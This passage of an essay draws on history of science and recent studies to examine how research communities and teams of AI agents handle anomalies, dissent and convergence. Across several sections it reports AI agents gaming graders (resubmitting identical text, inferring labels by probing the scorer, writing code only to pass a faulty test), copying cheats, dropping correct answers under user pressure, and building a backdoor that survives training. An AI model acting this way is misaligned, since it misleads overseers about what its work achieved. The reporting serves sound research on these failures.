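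Other studies directly measure how easily models give up a correct answer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), researchers asked two small models questions and then contradicted whatever the models answered. When the original answer was right, one model switched to a wrong answer 41.8% of the time and the other 43.1%. When the original answer was wrong, the models switched to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

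By these figures, contradicting a model at random improves its accuracy only if it was initially right less than about a quarter of the time. At 25%, the first model would lose about 10 correct answers in every 100 questions and gain about 9. The comparison makes contradiction look slightly worse than it is, because the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, but a model that changes correct answers this often is clearly not evaluating the objection.

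Larger models vary in how they respond to pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven frontier models in about 760,000 controlled replays. Under pressure, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Measuring only how often models change their answers would miss this difference. The models most affected by a user asserting the opposite answer were often not the ones most affected by a user merely expressing doubt, so an evaluation should include both. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models that sounded less certain at first were more likely to change their answers later.

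An agent can give up a hypothesis after one weak test and yet stay with a failing project for five days. A likely explanation is that it responds to each piece of bad news with the smallest change that addresses it, such as switching to a more modest hypothesis after a failed test or adding a caveat after a hostile review. Returning to the ambitious hypothesis with a better test would take much more work, and no single result or comment makes that necessary. The agents in the shadow evaluations began with their most ambitious ideas, so each change left them with a weaker one. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting."

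If this explanation is right, telling an agent to be more stubborn would not help, because it might defend the weak paper more firmly, and telling it to be more open to criticism might produce more caveats. It would be better to set different rules for hypotheses and projects. An agent would be allowed to drop a hypothesis only after showing that its test would have detected a real effect, for example by planting an artificial effect in the data and checking that the test finds it. Otherwise it would record the hypothesis as untested and keep it on the list.

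Lakatos's distinction gives a simple measure for the project as a whole. A caveat predicts nothing new, so a scaffold could count consecutive revisions that add only caveats. After three, say, it could require the agent to stop editing and pass the question, the data and the list of untested hypotheses, but not the draft, to a fresh copy of itself. The copy would propose a plan, and the agent would have to compare that plan with continuing to revise the draft, given the time and money left. An agent that had used 14 of its 120 hours would seldom have a good reason to continue.

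## How scientific communities receive unwelcome findings

Researchers have studied how scientists usually treat unwelcome findings, beyond single cases like Marshall's and Weber's. They have looked at citations, the publications of eminent scientists, and the scores that reviewers give to grant proposals.

Bernard Barber, one of the two sociologists who reconstructed the story of the floppy-eared rabbits, drew attention to scientists' resistance to discoveries in a 1961 paper in *Science*. He complained that scholars had studied it much less closely than religious and ideological resistance. In *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), a letter to another student of the subject, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg traced his interest back at least to Barber's paper.

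People who write about resistance to scientific discoveries usually give several reasons for it. A discovery may not connect with anything scientists already accept, or it may conflict with religious or political doctrine. It may come from an obscure author or another discipline, or be published where few people would read it. The standard example is Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, which he presented in 1865 and biologists neglected for 35 years.

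Nearly every neglected discovery fits something on such a list, but so do many claims that scientists were right to ignore, including wrong ones published by obscure people in obscure places. Researchers need a comparison to find out whether any of these reasons matters.

### Whether science advances one funeral at a time

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time." If Planck was right, older scientists should be slower than younger ones to accept a new theory. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 for Darwin's theory of evolution. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin note in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that this study and two later ones gave the idea little support. They suggest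 that scientists lose too much by ignoring a revolutionary theory, and that one person's influence may matter more in ordinary research, where no single result is decisive.

To test this, they studied what happened to small areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist died. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper one of them had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers on the same topic. It matched papers by keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignored who had cited or worked with whom. They treated each of the resulting 3,076 groups of papers as a subfield.

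Research topics rise and fall, so a subfield might have changed even if its star had not died. Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 comparison subfields in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. They matched these papers to the dead scientists' papers by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. They then compared how each affected subfield changed after the death with how its comparison subfields changed over the same period.

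After a star died, the star's former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Coauthors had written only about 11% of the work, so in a subfield with 100 papers, their 11 would fall by about 2 and the other 89 would rise by about 8. The overall increase of about 5% could be due to chance.

Most of the new work came from people, not necessarily young, who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on more recent research and on papers from outside the subfield. The number of papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 38% among the top 1% by citations, but did not clearly change among the bottom quarter.

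Few of the stars had the power to block rivals' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. After a star died, outsiders' output rose by about 13% if the star had been cited more than the median for the group, and by 4% if the star had been cited less. Surviving coauthors may also have kept people out. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14% if few of the star's coauthors had served on NIH panels, but showed no clear rise if more had. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because subfields with eminent stars or well-placed coauthors may differ in other ways.

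The study supports the saying better than it supports Planck's own claim. Planck was describing an old generation that would not change its mind, but the effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young and was small for older ones. The newcomers did not generally overturn what the star had believed. They also published no more in total than before, so each subfield's gain partly displaced work they would otherwise have done on other topics.

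A field can lose unwelcome findings without rejecting any. If a researcher decides not to look for problems with a famous scientist's result, there is no paper for a journal to reject. Counts of rejected papers will therefore understate how much a field discourages dissent.

### How novel work fares in citations

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined what happens to unusual work after publication. They treated a paper as novel if it cited journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair of journals added between 0 and 1 to the paper's score. A pair added little if other papers usually cited both journals alongside the same other journals, and close to 1 if the two shared almost none of these.

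Their example is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who built a machine that shaves thin slices off a block of tissue inside an electron microscope and photographs each new surface. Other scientists now use the method to trace connections between brain cells. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and each joined a materials science journal to one in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. They gave the paper a score of 5.79, among the top 1% in the field, but it did not enter the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

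Wang and colleagues scored 661,643 papers from 2001 and followed their citations for 15 years. Some 89% contained no new pair. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% for its field, and compared these papers with those that had no new pairs, after adjusting for field, number of references and number of authors:

| Outcome after 15 years | Odds for highly novel papers |
|---|---|
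| Top 1% by all citations | 57% higher |
| Top 1% by citations from their own field | No clear difference |
| Top 1% by citations from other fields | 95% higher |
| Bottom 10% by citations, rather than the middle 80% | 15% higher |

If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming one of the most cited, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance. Novelty raised the odds of both success and failure, and the success came from citations by readers in other fields.

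Recognition also came late. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1% by citations in the first two years after publication, and more likely only from the fourth year. They appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was about 17% lower than for comparable papers. The difference in journals did not fully explain the delay, because novel papers in leading journals were slow to gain citations too. Journals may also take longer to decide on such papers, according to Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), which draws on about 700,000 publications.

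In extreme cases, a paper attracts almost no attention for decades and then a great deal. Researchers call these papers "sleeping beauties", and Mendel's is the most famous. Because of survivorship bias, they are a poor guide to how many good papers scientists overlook. They also don't help much in deciding what to read, since a paper that will be recognized in 30 years can have the same citation record today as one that never will be.

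The measure used by Wang and colleagues has a similar gap. To exclude trivial combinations, they counted a new pair only if it appeared again within three years, which leaves out combinations that nobody took up at first. They checked how much their main results depended on this rule. More importantly, a novel combination is different from an anomaly. Rayleigh's letter about the weight of nitrogen led to the discovery of a new element, but it could easily have scored zero because it concerned a familiar gas and a familiar measurement. The study shows that readers are slow to use unfamiliar mixtures of knowledge, but not how they treat a result that contradicts them on their own subject.

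### How novel work fares in grant review

Citations can't show how a reviewer would have judged a more conventional version of the same idea. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) came closer in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by running part of a real grant competition at a leading US medical school. They collected 150 short research proposals on endocrine disease and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 faculty members, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

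A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared in the biomedical literature. After adjusting for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as length, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. But a straight line fits the pattern poorly, because a little more novelty raised scores among the less novel proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

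This estimate should be read with caution because its size depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the difference was only 0.25 points and could have been due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues also could not randomize novelty, only which reviewers saw each proposal, and they accept that highly novel proposals may actually have been worse.

Boudreau and colleagues have firmer evidence about expertise, because proposals were randomly assigned to reviewers. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. These experts don't seem to have been marking down competitors out of self-interest. They were no harsher on close proposals that were also novel, which should have threatened them most, and senior reviewers behaved like junior ones. Scores also didn't drop suddenly for the very closest proposals.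 Boudreau and colleagues conclude that experts see more of the flaws in work they know well, and that reviewers misjudge very novel work because they interpret it using knowledge that doesn't fit.

If they are right, a community can resist new ideas even when every reviewer is honest and anonymous. Adding reviewers won't help much either, because averaging evens out individual quirks but not a bias that all the reviewers share. If they all underrate an idea by a point, the average will be a point too low.

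### Why resistance is often reasonable

Resistance can be useful because most surprising claims are wrong, and Kuhn's warning about examining every anomaly applies to fields as well as to individual scientists. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a young field, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's work. They also suggest that the prospect of shaping a field may encourage scientists to take the risk of starting one. For these reasons, Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions from their results.

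Scientists can strongly resist a true claim at first and still accept it after enough independent confirmations. Suppose a surprising claim has a 1 in 20 chance of being true, and that an independent laboratory will confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. Each confirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine, so after two confirmations it has an 81% chance of being true. A much stranger claim that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches 42% after three confirmations and 87% after four. A scientist who initially considers a claim 50 times less likely than a colleague does therefore needs only about two more confirmations to reach a similar view.

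This defense works only if somebody does the tests. Gastroenterologists argued with Marshall about ulcers, and the argument led to experiments. Mendel's contemporaries mostly ignored him, so their opinion of his theory had no chance to change. The outsiders who stay away from a star scientist's subfield don't do the tests either. A skeptical community can reasonably demand a lot of evidence, but it should make sure someone can collect it.

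The defense also depends on the confirmations being independent, which they are not if every laboratory uses the same faulty reagent.

### Models as reviewers

A team with many research agents cannot read everything the agents produce, so it may ask other models to review the work. Models had mixed success as reviewers in the studies by Kirgis and colleagues and by Bao and colleagues.

Neither study varied whether a result agreed with the literature, so neither shows whether models favor conventional work. This would be easier to test with models than with people. Boudreau and colleagues could not give their reviewers the same proposal in a novel and a conventional form. A developer can give one copy of a model a paper whose result agrees with the literature, and give another copy a paper with the opposite result but the same methods, sample size and writing.

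The reviewer should judge separately whether the method is sound, whether the result is likely to be true, and whether someone should try to replicate it. A good reviewer may well think the contrary result is less likely to be true, but its rating of the method should not change, and it may have more reason to recommend a replication. A single overall score would mix these judgments and either penalize a model for reasonable doubt or hide unreasonable doubt.

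Some of the papers should also contain a planted error, such as a mislabeled control group. Suppose the model finds the error in 80% of papers with a surprising result and 40% of papers with an expected one. Its criticism of the surprising papers would be correct, but the model would still favor the consensus by passing more of the faulty papers that support it. The molecular biologists who scrutinized unexpected results more closely had the same weakness.

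Famous historical cases would make poor test material. If a model's training data includes accounts of *Helicobacter pylori* that show Marshall was right, its praise for the 1984 paper is little evidence of how it would have judged the paper in 1984. Developers need invented results, or real ones that appeared after the model's training data ended.

### Which human causes have a counterpart in agents

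AI agents have no direct counterpart to a scientist's career or reputation. A model has no grant to lose and no former supervisor to offend, so it has no professional reason to hold back when a team tells it to look for errors in the field's most admired result. This may be the largest advantage agents have over the outsiders who waited for a star scientist to die. The advantage disappears if the people who assign the work never give that instruction because they are protecting their own careers.

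Models could behave similarly. The studies of sycophancy found that they often abandon correct answers when a user contradicts them, and an agent may drop a result for much the same reason when it learns that a senior researcher disagrees. Its reports should therefore go through a first review without anyone's opinion attached.

The mistakes that Boudreau and colleagues attribute to limited knowledge are more likely to carry over to models, because they don't require self-interest. A model learns a subject mainly from published work, so if most papers repeat a mistaken assumption, the model will probably rate that assumption as more plausible than a correct objection. Researchers seldom publish the failed experiments that could have corrected the assumption.

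Further training can make the problem worse. Scientists are more willing to adopt ideas like their own, so a model trained to match their ratings, like the one Bao and colleagues built, will probably learn that preference too. Early citations would be an equally doubtful training target, since Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were cited less at first. An agent rewarded for citations after two years would learn to avoid some of the work that other fields later value most.

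Copies of one model also resemble the close-knit coauthors a star scientist leaves behind, because they tend to share blind spots. A panel of 100 copies will produce a very steady score, which a developer could easily mistake for agreement among independent experts. Models from different companies should make somewhat better panels, but they are trained on much of the same literature, so a team should measure how often they make the same mistakes.

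Developers replace models within months, so nobody has to wait decades for a new generation of reviewers. But the new model may learn from much the same papers as the old one, along with text the old one wrote. Replacing a reviewer helps only if the new one knows something different or reasons better. A team can keep every report its reviewers reject, with the data, and have each new model review a sample without seeing the earlier verdicts. A report that later reviewers rate much more highly than the first ones did would be a good candidate for replication.

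## Dividing the work among many researchers or agents

A research community can do better if some members pursue ideas that most of the community thinks are unlikely to work than if everyone pursues the most promising idea.

Kitcher (1990, *The Division of Cognitive Labor*) thinks chemistry and geology were both better off for having a few researchers who held out against the majority, even if the holdouts were being unreasonable. By the 1790s only Joseph Priestley and a few other chemists still defended the mistaken theory that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent, but the geologist Alexander du Toit went on developing Wegener's theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

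Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it explains how a scientist can work on an idea she doubts. Kitcher points out that it doesn't give her a reason to do so. If she wants to hold true beliefs herself, she should work on the theory most likely to be true. Working on a less likely theory makes sense only once she considers what other scientists are doing.

### Kitcher's chemists

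Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use them, and they still haven't found the structure.

In one version of his model, a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new person adds less than the one before. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *p* is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model building, and *k* is 0.2 for both. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed. The results are:

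| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Model building | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 68% |
| Best possible division | 11 | 9 | 70% |

The prize goes to whoever finds the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 20 chemists use X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance. One who switches to model building has a 5.4% chance, even though it is the worse method and nobody else is using it. Others follow until 6 have switched, at which point nobody can improve their chance by switching. As a group, selfish chemists therefore do almost as well as if a perfect planner had assigned their methods, and much better than if each had chosen the best method.

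This works less well if a method needs several people before it makes progress. In Kitcher's second formula, if 8 people are enough to realize a method's full potential, the chance of winning the prize falls from 2.5% to 1.3% for someone who switches to it alone, so nobody switches. If four people switched together, each would have a 3.75% chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move a whole group may be useful.

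Michael Strevens extended the argument to defend the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. On his account, society gives credit for what a discovery adds, and a second discovery of the same thing adds little. A scientist who joins a crowded project will probably get no credit even if the project succeeds, so a less promising project with fewer people can be the better choice.

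Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defense assumes findings will hold up. The priority rule gives little credit for repeating someone else's experiment, so it discourages the work that would show whether findings hold up. *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a project by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who argue that Kitcher's and Strevens's conclusions fail under slightly weaker assumptions. Those conclusions depend, for example, on the chemists knowing how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed. Kitcher replies that scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are working on something.

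A developer running a team of agents has roughly the power of Kitcher's imaginary "philosopher-monarch", who assigns every scientist to a project, so the developer doesn't need a prize to divide the work. The developer could put 9 of 20 agents on the less promising method and tell them to stay there. But the calculation assumes that the two groups actually do different things.

### When sharing results does harm

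Researchers who start out divided may not stay divided once they hear one another's results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example of four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think the new treatment is probably better test it. It is in fact better, but each experiment happens to give a result that counts slightly against it, one that has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse.

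After the four share these results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now expects the new treatment to be better, so nobody tests it again, and they learn nothing about it from further work with the old one. Two such results in a row happen 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would still have put the probability at 0.56 and run another experiment.

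Zollman then simulated larger groups. In each round, every researcher used the treatment that looked better to them, saw the results of the people they were linked to, and updated their beliefs. Groups in which everyone was linked to everyone else settled on the wrong treatment more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each person heard from only two neighbors, but the ring was much slower. The same trade-off between speed and accuracy appeared when Zollman tried every possible network of three to six people.

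*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that having fewer links between researchers helps only when the problem is very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. With ten researchers, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage over the fully linked group to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage disappeared. The advantage also shrinks in large groups. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully linked group 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully linked group.

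The effect grows when each researcher collects less data per round. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore find it odd to recommend withholding data just when data are scarce. They would prefer researchers who keep testing both options, or a rule about how much evidence a group needs before it drops an option. Either would help keep a group from dropping a good idea because of unlucky early results, while letting everyone see all the data.

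Zollman (2025) agrees in a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, that diversity matters mainly for difficult problems. He also cites several experiments in which groups of people searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they saw less of one another's work. Anomalies in alignment research may often be difficult in this sense, because a team may have only a few expensive training runs in which to see a small effect.

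A group's accuracy also depends on what its members share. Zollman describes a game in which players take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and guessing aloud whether it holds more red or more blue. A player who draws two blues and a red, but has heard three people say "red", should say "red" too. Everyone after that should do the same, so their guesses carry no new information, and the whole group can be wrong even when most of the marbles drawn were blue. This would not happen if the players announced their draws instead of their guesses. Agents should share their data along with their conclusions.

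### Why independence matters

A small case shows how much a group can gain from separate tests. Suppose a known method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one 60%, although nobody yet knows the second figure. A group tries the new method ten times and drops it if it succeeds four times or fewer. This happens with probability 0.166. Five groups could handle the decision in several ways:

| What the five groups do | Chance that all of them drop the better method |
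|---|---|
| Follow the first group's trial | 0.166 |
| Pool 50 attempts and drop the method if fewer than half succeed | 0.057 |
| Run separate trials before sharing anything | 0.0001 |
| Run separate trials but make identical errors | 0.166 |

The third figure is so low (0.166 to the fifth power) because the method is lost only if all five groups drop it. For the same reason, separate trials often fail to eliminate poor methods. If the new method succeeded only 40% of the time, at least one of the five groups would still keep it about 90% of the time. The groups therefore need to share their results after the first trial and test the methods that remain.

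The fourth row is the main worry with agents. Copies of a model won't all have the same bad luck, but their shared blind spots may lead them all to choose the same faulty grader. Even occasional agreement of this kind removes most of the benefit. If the five results are identical one time in ten and independent otherwise, the chance that all five groups drop the method is about 0.017, which is 130 times what it would be if the results were always independent.

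### Reruns that went the same way

Arcadia Impact's alignment team has seen that agents can behave similarly when it repeats a project. In each run, four to six Claude agents work on one alignment task for up to about 16 hours. They submit findings, read one another's submissions, and compete on a leaderboard scored by a test they can't see.

One task was to train a model to have a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input) that further training would not remove. The test was too easy, and the agents soon had no room to improve on it. They invented harder tests and found a method that worked, which made this the team's most successful run. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new agents also concluded that the test was too easy, built harder ones, and tried equivalent strategies.

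Another task was to gather evidence that Claude's opinions about AI safety have spread to the researchers who use it, and to write a blog post arguing this. A language model scored the posts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the scores varied by chance, and were resubmitting the same text hoping for a higher one. The team repeated the task without human intervention, using Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5 and giving the agents more time, and much the same thing happened. The agents in both runs found the same unusual piece of evidence, which was what share of the changes to a popular testing framework Claude had written.

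The two repeats used models from one company and nearly the same instructions, so they can't separate the model's influence from the task's. People competing for a noisy score might also resubmit their work. Still, it would have been a mistake to treat the second run as independent confirmation of the first, and changing to another Claude model did not fix this.

The leaderboard was a kind of prize, but it didn't spread the agents out as the prize in Kitcher's model would. In his model, each chemist who joins a crowded method makes the others less likely to win. On the leaderboard, an agent could copy the leader, submit a trivial variation and take first place by luck. In a third task, one agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor.

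### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

If agents tend to converge, scientists who use AI might too. In the largest study of this, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and measured how widely batches of papers were spread. Papers that used AI were 4.63% less spread out than those that didn't. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

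Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, so individual scientists had little reason to avoid it. Hao and colleagues found that the topics with the most data attracted the most AI work. Papers that cited an AI paper also engaged less with one another. The University of Chicago's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities* describes this pattern as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

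The 4.63% difference is small, and some of it may be an artifact of the measurement, because papers that share a method also share vocabulary. AI papers were less than 1% of the total, so a narrower range among them doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, and Hao and colleagues call their results for language models preliminary.

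There is only weak evidence that language models have narrowed science so far. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) found that scientists who adopted them for writing cited more diverse earlier work, including more books and newer, less-cited papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that many trends in language, methods of reasoning and collaboration did not change after 2022. We can learn little from these findings about what will happen when agents choose the topics, because a scientist who uses a model to draft a paper has usually chosen the topic already.

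### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also pass on bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent would report the anomaly or submit correct code that failed, while a cheating agent would hide the anomaly by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

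When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which was labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests was enough to start the cheating. In the first round, before there was any work to copy, 33% of team members cheated.

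Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it, since a rejected cheat still shows them how to pass the test. When a reviewing model read the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating spread somewhat further when the links were random than when neighbors were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to be sure. On a second problem, none of the agents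 in the networks cheated, so the habit doesn't always last.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a developer can't assume that one company's models are safe.

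### Problems that no agent owns

Even agents that behave well alone can miss a problem in a team, because each takes responsibility only for its own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

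With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so the gap did not simply grow with ability.

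Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and, when they did discover this, less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

A research project divided among agents could fail in the same way. Suppose one agent trains a model, another grades its answers and a third writes the report. If the grader returns blank scores for one kind of answer, each agent can complete its own task correctly and leave the anomaly for another to investigate.

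### Which remedies have been tested

Using different models is the most obvious way to make agents' errors less alike, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether it works. Every team that Srinivasan and colleagues studied ran on a single model, and Arcadia Impact only replaced one Claude model with another. Vaid's results offer some hope that mixing models would help, since an agent that reports a faulty test would be useful among others that copy. But the honest agent might be outnumbered, so a developer should test the mixed team itself.

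There is more evidence for withholding information. Simulations and experiments with people support it, and so does Vaid's test of agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then moved to a new problem with an empty record. When the agents continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat. Arcadia Impact similarly saw an agent return to gathering data after a restart, although the agent went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

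Agents don't need to stay isolated for long. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods for improving group problem solving work by keeping people's solutions varied for longer before they agree. A scaffold could have each agent record its first plan and run its first test alone, then share all the data with every agent. This would keep most of the benefit of the five separate trials without the long delays of Zollman's ring, but it would not remove errors that every copy makes.

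A third remedy is to assign an agent to disagree. Neither Vaid nor Srinivasan and colleagues tested an agent told to argue against the team regardless of its own view, but both tested something similar. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but only 18 did when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabeled. A dissenting agent should therefore see a result before the team approves it.

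Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. A research team could give one agent the same authority over anomalies. That agent would run the experiment from start to finish, look for odd results that fall between the other agents' tasks, and have the power to hold back a report until someone explained them. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this arrangement on safety goals the agents already knew about, so it may work less well for an anomaly nobody expects.

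A developer can also combine these remedies with Kitcher's division of labor by assigning some agents to an unpopular explanation and judging them on how well they test it. If they competed on a shared leaderboard, they would have a reason to abandon that explanation as soon as another agent took the lead.

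## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

In 2026 Anthropic published two projects in which teams of agents did alignment research largely on their own. The problem in each project had a numerical score. In both projects the agents outscored human researchers, and some agents tried to cheat.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model in place of the person and testing how well a stronger model can learn from the weak model's flawed answers. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this smaller problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

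In the main task, a model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. A teacher with half a billion parameters labeled the training examples, and a student with four billion learned from them. The score is called the performance gap recovered:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible result is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

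Each agent worked in its own sandbox, posted findings to a shared forum, and uploaded code that the others could download. It sent its predictions to a separate server for scoring. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Agents without these suggestions soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. Agents have converged on similar ideas in other team experiments too.

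Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents because they had many more hours. They could also submit as often as they liked, so their best score was partly luck. Wen and colleagues accept that their test set was in effect a validation set, since it was used to choose among methods.

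Trying the methods on other tasks is a fairer test. The best one scored 0.94 when the student had to check answers to math problems and 0.47, about double the human baseline, when it had to check computer programs. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on programs. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much weaker on programs than on math.

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective one. However, the full report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, which was not the agents' highest score, so their best method may never have been tested at that scale.

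The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or identified which model had written each solution and which models were usually correct. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Agents also learned the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose.

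The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified the entries involved.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behavior that researchers can already measure. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behavior out of a small model. They searched for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

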